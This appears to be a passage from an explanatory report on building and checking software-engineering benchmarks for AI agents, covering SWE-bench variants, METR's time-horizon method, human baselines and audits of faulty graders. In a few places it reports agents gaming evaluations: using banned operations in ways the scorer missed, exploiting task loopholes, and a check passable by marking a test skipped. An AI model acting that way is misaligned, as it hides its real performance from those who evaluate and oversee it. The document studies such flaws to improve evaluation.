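| SWE-bench Multimodal | 1,478 | 619 | 42% | Researchers |
| SWE-rebench | About 153,400 | 21,336 | 14% | A language model |
| SWE-rebench V2 | About 580,000 | 32,079 | 6% | An agent |

The methods start with different filters, so these percentages can't be used to rank them by quality. They do show that when automation makes setup easy, researchers can accept losing most of their candidates. SWE-rebench V2 is mainly for training agents, which requires far more tasks than testing them does.

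*Longtail-SWE* (2026) drew on a larger collection, SWE-rebench V2, to create a benchmark of 202 tasks in 13 less common programming languages. Its pipeline repairs faulty descriptions and tests so that hard tasks don't have to be thrown out. The best system tested solved 81.5% of the tasks on the first attempt.

### Building a benchmark from a written specification

SWE-rebench automates one kind of benchmark, for which researchers had already decided what a task should look like. *BenchMeUp*, which Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) presented in October 2026, starts from a researcher's written description of the desired tasks, where to find them and how to judge a solution. It works in four phases:

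1. A language model turns the specification into search rules and a construction plan. If the researcher asks for "popular" projects, for example, the rules might require at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.
2. Several agents search for candidates that satisfy the rules.
3. Other agents build the tasks, and a program reruns each one in a fresh container, which is a clean, isolated software environment.
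4. The program packages the finished tasks so that the same commands work for all of them.

Bouzenia and Pradel asked agents to build 50 tasks of each of four kinds: repairing bugs in Java programs, reproducing reported issues, finding compiler settings that make C programs run faster, and fixing warnings from a code-checking tool. The agents built 198 of the 200 tasks, and 196 passed the final packaging checks. On average, each task took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 in model fees. Rerunning the tasks in a fresh container was essential, because 55% failed there at least once before the agents corrected them. Many had depended on something left over in the agent's own container.

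The researchers then checked every task against its source, the specification and the expected outcome, and 180 of the 198 met all the criteria. When they gave the same specifications to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, only 10 of its 200 tasks did. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of BenchMeUp's design, because BenchMeUp used a strong model, Claude Opus 5, for planning and searching, while Codex had only the cheaper model that BenchMeUp used for construction. BenchMeUp also checks for several of the criteria as it works and corrects tasks that fail them. Even so, simply asking an agent for a benchmark was not enough, since many of Codex's tasks were duplicates, lacked required files or would not build.

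Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 tasks by hand and judged 37 to be valid. Of the other three, two used a problem description the agent had written instead of the original issue, and one had a test for code unrelated to the issue. Six of the 40 had a flaw in the command that decides whether a solution is correct. In one of these, a solution could pass by marking the test as skipped. Rerunning a task in a clean environment can't reveal such flaws, because the faulty check returns the same wrong result every time. The researchers therefore recommend that people inspect a sample before using any benchmark built this way.

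The issue-reproduction tasks are more varied than those in an established benchmark of the same kind, coming from 33 projects rather than 12. Most of the pull requests date from 2026.

### Strengths and selection effects of mining

Mined tasks are likely to be realistic because somebody wanted each change, a maintainer accepted it, and people who knew the project wrote the tests. Since each task costs around a dollar, researchers can also cover many more projects and replace old tasks regularly.

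The main weakness is that developers didn't write the issues and tests to serve as benchmark tasks. As OpenAI points out, issues and pull requests are part of a collaboration, often with long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. They may settle the details of a fix in the comments, and the programmer then writes tests for that particular fix. An agent that receives only the original issue has to pass tests that depend on a discussion it never saw. It also usually can't ask questions, as the people involved could.

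Designers can discard tasks where missing details cause trouble, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, but the remaining tasks are then unusually clear. They can instead add the details, as Deng and colleagues did, but the agent then gets a more precise specification than most programmers do.

The filters also exclude some kinds of work more than others. The table shows the likely effect of each condition, inferred from what the condition requires.

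| Condition for keeping a change | Work that it tends to exclude |
|---|---|
| A maintainer merged it | Proposals that maintainers rejected, including those where the right answer was to change nothing |
| It has a linked issue | Work that developers planned in meetings or private messages |
| It changes the tests | Documentation, visual design and work on poorly tested projects |
| At least one test goes from failing to passing | Pure refactoring and many speed improvements, which leave the test results the same |
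| The tests don't call newly named code | New features that add functions or classes |
| The software still installs and runs | Projects with obsolete components, special hardware or very slow builds |
| The issue is clear | Problems where much of the work is finding out what the user needs |

As in SWE-bench Verified, these conditions together favor small bug fixes. Kabir reports that the median gold patch in SWE-bench Multilingual changes only ten lines. The bias is avoidable, since Deng and colleagues found plenty of large changes once they required them and wrote new descriptions. Badertdinov and colleagues dropped the requirement for a linked issue and produced more than 120,000 additional tasks for training. But a language model wrote the missing descriptions after reading the pull request and its solution, so the researchers had to screen them for hints that gave away the answer.

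Tasks can also come from requests that people originally wrote for an AI. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) takes them from records of people using AI to write software. The project reconstructed 356 candidate tasks and kept 242, from 61 repositories. It lost only one candidate at the software environment stage, but 62 at the stage that covered the task statement and grading rubric. For SWE-bench Multimodal, researchers had to discard more than half of the candidates because they could not run them. As agents take over the technical setup, more of the work is deciding what a request means and what counts as fulfilling it.

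AI developers have partly moved away from the SWE-bench family. Of the three model reports that Berndt and colleagues examined in October 2026, only the one for Claude Opus 5.5 included SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual or Multimodal.

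## Writing new tasks and timing people on them

Designers who write tasks from scratch can avoid many of the problems of mining. They can put everything the solver needs into the instructions, keep the solution off the internet and make the tasks as long as they like. This takes much more work, because someone has to invent each task, build its environment and check that it is possible. METR also pays people to attempt its tasks, so that it can express an AI's ability in human working time. These figures depend heavily on how well METR measures those times.

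### HCAST

HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplies most of METR's longer tasks. Each task has instructions, starter files such as code, data or documentation, and a program that scores the result between 0 and 1. The instructions are usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs long. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of these tasks in 2025, covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. An agent can complete all of them by running commands and editing text. The table shows four examples from the study.

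| Task family | Human time | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| wikipedia_research | 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| oxdna_simple | 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules |
| munge_data | 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| cuda_backtesting | 8 hours | Make a program for testing financial trades 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

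The 97 tasks belong to 46 families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can make a 3×3 crossword can probably make a 5×5 one, so METR gives less weight to tasks from large families. Each task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n, which means a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR considers solving 1,000 one-hour math problems to be a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

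METR paid outside contributors to write some of the tasks. In an early call for submissions, it asked for tasks that would take a professional more than two hours, and ideally some that would take more than 20 hours. It wanted failures to reflect an agent's ability and not a bug, and it preferred work that suited agents, such as writing code or using the command line. In a January post about the limits of its method, METR (2026) added that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but accepts that choosing tasks by what models can't yet do could bias the comparison.

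METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so that models don't train on them. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) lists four privacy labels, ranging from tasks that only METR has seen to tasks with a public solution that a model could easily memorize. The labels rely partly on trust. abstractapplic, who wrote one of the private tasks, points out that METR could not be sure that a contributor hadn't used the same idea elsewhere. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) counted 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks then in use as public.

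Tasks written for a benchmark can still have faults. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced an expansion from 170 to 228 tasks and reported that METR had removed 15 old tasks and revised 53. Most of these had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. METR changed its figure for how long a person takes on 26 of the 53 revised tasks.

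AI can't yet take over the design of such tests. Agents can build many tasks of a kind a researcher has already specified, as BenchMeUp did, but deciding what to test is harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November 2026. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

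### RE-Bench

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each designed to take an expert about eight hours.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a language model, without changing what it does | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a graphics-chip program that computes running totals | Running time |
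| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal table of words is scrambled | Error in predicting web text |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small experiments to predict the best size and training length for a larger model | Quality of the chosen settings and accuracy of the prediction |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without operations such as division | Error in predicting web text |
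| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | Win rate against two other versions, with another model as judge |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build a harness that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming puzzles | Share of 175 puzzles solved |

On HCAST, METR measures how long people take to reach a target score. On RE-Bench, it gives people eight hours per task and uses their average score as the pass mark, so every task counts as eight hours of human work, even if some are harder than others.

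The rules are sometimes hard to enforce automatically. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models working on the restricted text-prediction task sometimes used banned operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect. They concluded that this did not meaningfully affect their results.

Models have improved quickly on RE-Bench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which compiles METR's published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 3% of its attempts, GPT-5 on 38% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 62%. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested in February 2026, passed on 97%. In METR's March analysis of the five RE-Bench tasks still in its suite, the last jump came from the chatbot task, which Opus 4.5 never passed and Opus 4.6 passed every time, and the programming puzzles, where the pass rate rose from 25% to 100%.

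The top pass rate on RE-Bench therefore has almost no room left to rise, although models can still improve their raw scores. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR tested at the same time as Opus 4.6, passed only 25% of its attempts. METR suggests that Opus 4.6 is especially good at problems where the goal is to keep improving a number.

### SWAA

The shortest HCAST tasks take people about a minute, which is too long for the oldest language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, failed every HCAST task. To measure such models, METR wrote 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), that take people between one and 30 seconds.

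Three of the five SWAA families are multiple-choice decisions: picking a file, choosing which team should investigate an alert, and deciding where to send a request. One task is to pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. The other two families are completing a word of code and doing simple arithmetic. GPT-2 got 40% of the SWAA tasks right, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. GPT-2 may have got some right by luck, since a guess on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being correct.

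METR's usual way of timing people adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much to time a two-second task accurately. Its employees instead answered the questions in a custom web application that timed only how long they took to read and answer each one. Three or four people attempted each task, and 236 of the 249 attempts succeeded.

These small tasks made it much easier for METR to measure a trend. Megan Kinniment of METR, in a reply to abstractapplic, described an early version of the study that used only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of one another. When the researchers extended that trend by one year, the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years.

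METR considers SWAA lower in quality than some other easy benchmarks, such as GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. In another reply to abstractapplic, Thomas Kwa, the 2025 study's lead author, wrote that Claude had written many of the SWAA questions. Kwa argued that this matters little for the long-term trend, because a different set of easy questions probably wouldn't change the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 tenfold.

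### DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench

The company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks in DeepSWE for existing open-source projects but never submitted the resulting changes to those projects, so the projects' histories contain no solution for a model to train on or look up. Agents also work without internet access, according to Epoch AI. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), a member of the Datacurve team, describes the benchmark as a test of whether agents can make substantial changes when there is no published answer.

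For each task, Datacurve also wrote tests that check what the finished software does. These should reject fewer correct solutions than the tests in mined benchmarks, because Datacurve wrote them knowing that many different solutions would have to pass. The agent never sees the tests, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page.

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can carry out a whole job through a command line, such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a server. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) says each task in version 2.0 has written instructions, a container with the necessary software, a set of tests and a working solution. The solution proves that the task is possible. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), people wrote and checked all 89 tasks in that version, which fall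 into 16 categories, including security, scientific computing and games. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks.

Writing tasks by hand gives designers control, but they may invent problems that rarely come up. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so a high score may be a poor predictor of performance on routine work.

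Neither suite provides the kind of human comparison METR wants. The DeepSWE records that Berndt and colleagues examined contain no measure of difficulty, and the expert times in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are only estimates.

### How METR times people

METR's baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR records their screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. It pays them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

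For HCAST, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460, or 62%. They discarded failures and attempts with other problems, such as the use of banned AI tools. For 21 HCAST tasks, they had no successful baseline and estimated the time from evidence such as informal trial runs or times for similar tasks. The whole study used more than 800 baselines from the three suites, totaling 2,529 hours. Kwa put the cost of baselining at over $150,000.

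If several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, found by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. For two people who take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The geometric mean gives less weight to a few very slow attempts, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicted models' success better. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

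The researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25% to 75% of the time. A ten-minute task may therefore involve less than three minutes of actual work. Across all task lengths, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information that a model may not need to look up, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

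The times also depend on whom METR hires. Top engineers would be faster, and so would people who already knew the code. When METR compared contractors with the maintainers of one of its own projects, the maintainers were faster. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours.

### The time-horizon formula

METR combines these human times with an agent's results by fitting a curve:

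p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is 50%.

Suppose that an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86. For a four-hour task, using natural logarithms,

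p = σ(0.86 × (ln 60 − ln 240)) = σ(0.86 × −1.386) = σ(−1.19) ≈ 23%

The same formula gives the task length at which the agent should succeed 80% of the time:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 60 × (1/4)^(1/0.86) ≈ 12 minutes

The 1/4 comes from the odds, since an 80% success rate means one failure for every four successes. An agent with the same 60-minute horizon but a β of 1.5 would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes and only an 11% chance on the four-hour task. So two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

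For each agent, a program finds the values of h and β that make the agent's actual pattern of passes and failures most likely, taking the family weights into account. The method resembles item response theory, which test designers use to estimate both the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of test takers. The main difference is that METR uses human time as the measure of difficulty, rather than estimating difficulty from the agents' results. This lets METR report ability in minutes or hours, but it also means that errors in the human times carry over into the horizons.

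A 60-minute horizon means that an agent has about a 50% success rate on tasks that take people an hour. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The success rate is an average, and an agent may reliably pass some one-hour tasks and reliably fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. When METR looked at its results on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it had always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

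The curve also assumes that multiplying the human time by a given factor always makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. One possible reason is that people spend much of a short task reading instructions, and that reading time isn't closely related to the task's difficulty.

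The choice of curve can lower an agent's 50% horizon when the agent does better on easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallow. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

### When the time labels are wrong

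SWE-bench Verified also has human times, but they are estimates. Reviewers judged how long each task would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and chose one of four ranges: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. To calculate time horizons from these labels, Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of each range's limits, which gave tasks in the shortest range a time of 3.9 minutes.

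They then asked baseliners to attempt six of the tasks. The four labeled as taking under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, which gives a geometric mean of

(8 × 26 × 67 × 84)^(1/4) ≈ 33 minutes

This is more than eight times the assumed 3.9 minutes, and only one of the four attempts was within the labeled range. The two tasks labeled as taking one to four hours were much closer, averaging 132 minutes against an assumed 120. This may be partly because the baseliners were new to the code, while the reviewers had imagined someone who knew it. Time spent learning the code lengthens a short task proportionally more than a long one.

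Errors like this can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model's true horizon is 16 minutes and a model released a year later has a horizon of 128 minutes. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the labels on short tasks are eight times too low and those on long tasks are right, the first model's measured horizon is only two minutes. The increase from two to 128 minutes looks like six doublings, or one every two months. (If all the labels were eight times too low, both horizons would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would be correct.)

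The results for real models show a similar pattern.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

o1's horizon is about six times Claude 3 Opus's on METR's tasks and about 60 times on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for 2024 models. They think the low estimates for easy tasks may explain the difference. Four tasks are not enough to confirm this, and the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of work.

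Measured times are more accurate than researchers' estimates, but they are still noisy. In a March analysis, METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, compared with a factor of four for researchers' estimates. Averaging reduces the noise. If the errors are independent, the geometric mean of four people's times should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length in 80% of cases.

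Random errors in the recorded times inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest times are likely to include many whose times are too high by chance. To estimate this effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The result suggested that correcting for random error could lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. As a simpler check, it capped all times at eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

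Price is another possible substitute for human time, since clients should pay more for longer jobs. But OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance work. The METR researcher who reported this in January 2026 could not explain it.

### Leaving out failed attempts

METR calculates a task's time only from successful attempts, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are. If three people finish a task in two, three and four hours and three others give up after six, the recorded time is 2.9 hours, the geometric mean of the three successful times. The problem is greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed.

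abstractapplic gives an extreme example, based on the fact that most baseliners had to stop after eight hours. Imagine one task that takes people anywhere from one to ten hours, with all times equally likely, and another that takes from one to 100 hours. Only people who finish within eight hours count, so both tasks would get about the same recorded time. Yet about 78% of people would finish the first task by then, and only 7% the second.

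Kwa and colleagues left failures out because measuring how people's success rate rises with time would have required many more attempts at each task, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of the right expertise. METR's bonuses added to these failures, since a stuck baseliner could often earn more by guessing quickly or moving on to another task. The researchers calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the baseliners themselves, although METR was willing to pay them for up to eight hours per task. They consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

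Survival analysis offers a compromise. Medical researchers use it when a study ends before they know how long every patient will live. Here, a failed six-hour attempt would count as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

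This correction works in the opposite direction to METR's correction for random error, so it's unclear whether the recorded times of long tasks are too high or too low overall. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, those tasks would look too short compared with easy ones, which could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons.

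### A contributor's criticism and METR's reply

abstractapplic had even less confidence in the estimated times than in the measured ones. Nobody completed abstractapplic's own task under METR's timing conditions, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom abstractapplic had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. abstractapplic trusted the tester but objected to the incentive. The published data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

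Errors of this sort could exaggerate progress. Measured tasks tend to be easier than estimated ones. Leaving out failures makes the measured tasks look even easier, and contributors had an incentive to make the estimated tasks look longer. abstractapplic checked for this by repeating METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, and was surprised to find almost no change. One suggested explanation was that models in 2025 failed most of the estimated tasks, so the exact length of those tasks made little difference.

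A second check, using only fully private HCAST tasks, at first moved the projected date at which AI could complete month-long tasks from before 2030 to 2039. Kinniment replied that removing the other suites had also removed nearly all the easy tasks, which are needed to measure older models. After putting the SWAA tasks back, abstractapplic got a date of mid-2030 and corrected the post.

Kwa agreed that baselines for every task would be better, but said METR had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars because good tasks are so expensive. Kinniment said METR was more confident that an exponential trend exists than in its exact doubling time, and least confident in the horizon of any particular model. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis supports that ranking.

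Tasks with estimated human times matter more now because newer models can complete some of the long ones. In its January 2026 suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that if those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Newsroom America reports that the November update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. Paying several experts to attempt each new task would cost even more.

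## Checking that the grader accepts correct work and rejects bad work

Realistic tasks and accurate human times are of little use if the grader marks solutions incorrectly. Rejecting correct solutions makes the agent look worse than it is, and accepting bad ones makes it look better.

If a share p of an agent's solutions are correct, and the grader rejects a share r of correct solutions and accepts a share a of bad ones, the expected score is

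score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

A grader that rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of bad ones would give a score of 73% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) to an agent that is correct 90% of the time, and 31% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) to one that is correct 30% of the time. The two errors almost cancel out for the weaker agent, but the stronger one loses 17 points, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42. Wrong rejections therefore lower scores more as agents improve, because a strong agent produces many correct solutions and few bad ones. Repeating the runs doesn't help much, since a test that rejects a valid approach will reject it every time.

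### Tests that demand more than the task describes

Programmers wrote the tests in a mined benchmark to check their own fixes, so the tests may reject other correct fixes. OpenAI describes two examples in its February 2026 article on SWE-bench Verified.

The task pylint-4551 concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue asks for the diagrams to show declared types, such as "String" for text. The human fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent produces correct diagrams but gives its helper a different name, the tests stop with an error before they check any diagrams. This task got past both the SWE-bench filter for newly named functions and the expert review for SWE-bench Verified.

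The task sympy-18199 concerns a function that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and extended the function to values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three fixes, but the task description includes only the issue about zero. OpenAI found that models often made the fix described and then failed the tests for the other two.

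OpenAI calls tests "narrow" if they require one way of writing the solution, as in the pylint task, and "wide" if they check behavior that the task description omits, as in the SymPy task.

### How many tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed

OpenAI's audit covered 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in about 82 tasks (59.4%). Narrow tests affected 35.5% of the 138 tasks, wide tests 18.8%, and other problems 5.1%.

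The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark of 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, some of which may have flawed tests that o3 happened to pass. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

According to OpenAI, the flaws made these tasks extremely difficult or impossible. Most can't be strictly impossible. If all 82 were, no model could score above 83.6%, but by September 2026 the best model had scored 97%, so it must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have remembered some of the original fixes from training and may have guessed what other tests required.

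A much smaller check by METR seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that the SWE-bench grader had rejected, and found valid patches for only one issue (3.7%). But OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have bad tests. METR's patches came from a pilot and a follow-up check and were not a random sample.

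The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject correct solutions, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. An agent can fail a badly flawed task simply because its patch doesn't work. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one bad result would be consistent with a true rate from under 1% to nearly 20%. The two findings don't contradict each other. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors.

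Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to check all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for tests that would reject a reasonable correct fix. Each model was given the task's description and tests, and a task was flagged if both models classified its tests as too strict. On tasks that people had already assessed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%.

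In one flagged task, a Django date field crashed when someone entered a very large year. According to the issue, a fix only had to stop the crash, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0". The test therefore rejects a fix that returns whatever the person typed, even though the field already does this for other invalid dates.

The top 30 agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested fix. Of these, 61% passed. When they forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so some patches pass simply because the tests are weaker.

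If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu call this an upper bound, because a patch may be wrong in exactly the part that the looser test no longer checks. For example, one loosened test was meant to check for the location of the Pylint program but would accept any full file path containing "pylint".

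### Audits and repairs of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July it published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then conducted two separate in-depth reviews of only those tasks. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

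Both percentages count the other 445 tasks as sound, so the real share could be higher. The engineers were more likely than the agents to notice tests that were too lenient. This was the main problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, had published its own audit in May. It drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, collected three attempts at each from ten model setups, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro's grader rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted bad work 8.5% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%. VentureBeat also reports a total error rate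 of 32% for SWE-bench Pro. That is about the sum of its two error rates, so they are presumably shares of all attempts and can't be used as r and a in the formula above.

Datacurve's random sample is better than OpenAI's filtered one for estimating the grader's overall error rate, but it has only 30 tasks, and no person confirmed the language model's verdicts. Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the result. It supplies coding data for training and evaluating models, according to Y Combinator's *Datacurve* page, and the audit made its own benchmark look much better than SWE-bench Pro, which its competitor Scale AI made. Brandom (2025), in *Datacurve raises $15 million to take on Scale AI*, describes investors looking for alternatives to Scale AI. Datacurve did publish its tasks and the agents' full runs, so others can check the verdicts.

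Scale AI has since revised the benchmark with another company, Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89. They classified each of these 480 tasks by its main problem.

| Problem | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
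| The instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check the wrong things | 1 | 33 |
| The grading program or software environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but that is not the share of tasks with wrong grades. Most of the 228 repairs to grading programs and environments limited which tests the program runs, to prevent crashes and timeouts that would have affected only some attempts. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements, 19% of the benchmark, are closer to what both OpenAI and Aggarwal and Hu were looking for. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the original tasks, but the researchers had no set of known sound tasks from this benchmark on which to measure false alarms.

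A small change to a task's instructions can change its results. In one task, an agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac, and the test required the name "Sample" for a file called Sample.app. The old instructions didn't say to remove the ".app", and every system tested on that version failed. After the engineers added that detail, all five systems they tested solved the task.

### Tests that let bad solutions pass

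To study lenient tests, researchers check passing patches for mistakes. In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues compared 251 passing patches, generated by SWE-agent using GPT-4, with the human-written gold patches. They judged that 31% had passed only because the tests were weak: 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. Among the 112 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, 22% were incorrect or incomplete.

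The researchers made these judgments by reading the code, which can lead to mistakes. One patch they call incorrect lets a program go through a set of items in reverse order. They write that the human fix reverses the whole dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses only its keys. In Python, however, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so the two versions should produce the same result.

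Running the code gives firmer evidence. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) retested 877 patches that three agents had written and SWE-bench Verified had accepted. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the researchers ran all the developers' other tests. They found that 7.8% of the patches failed at least one. Counting these as failures lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

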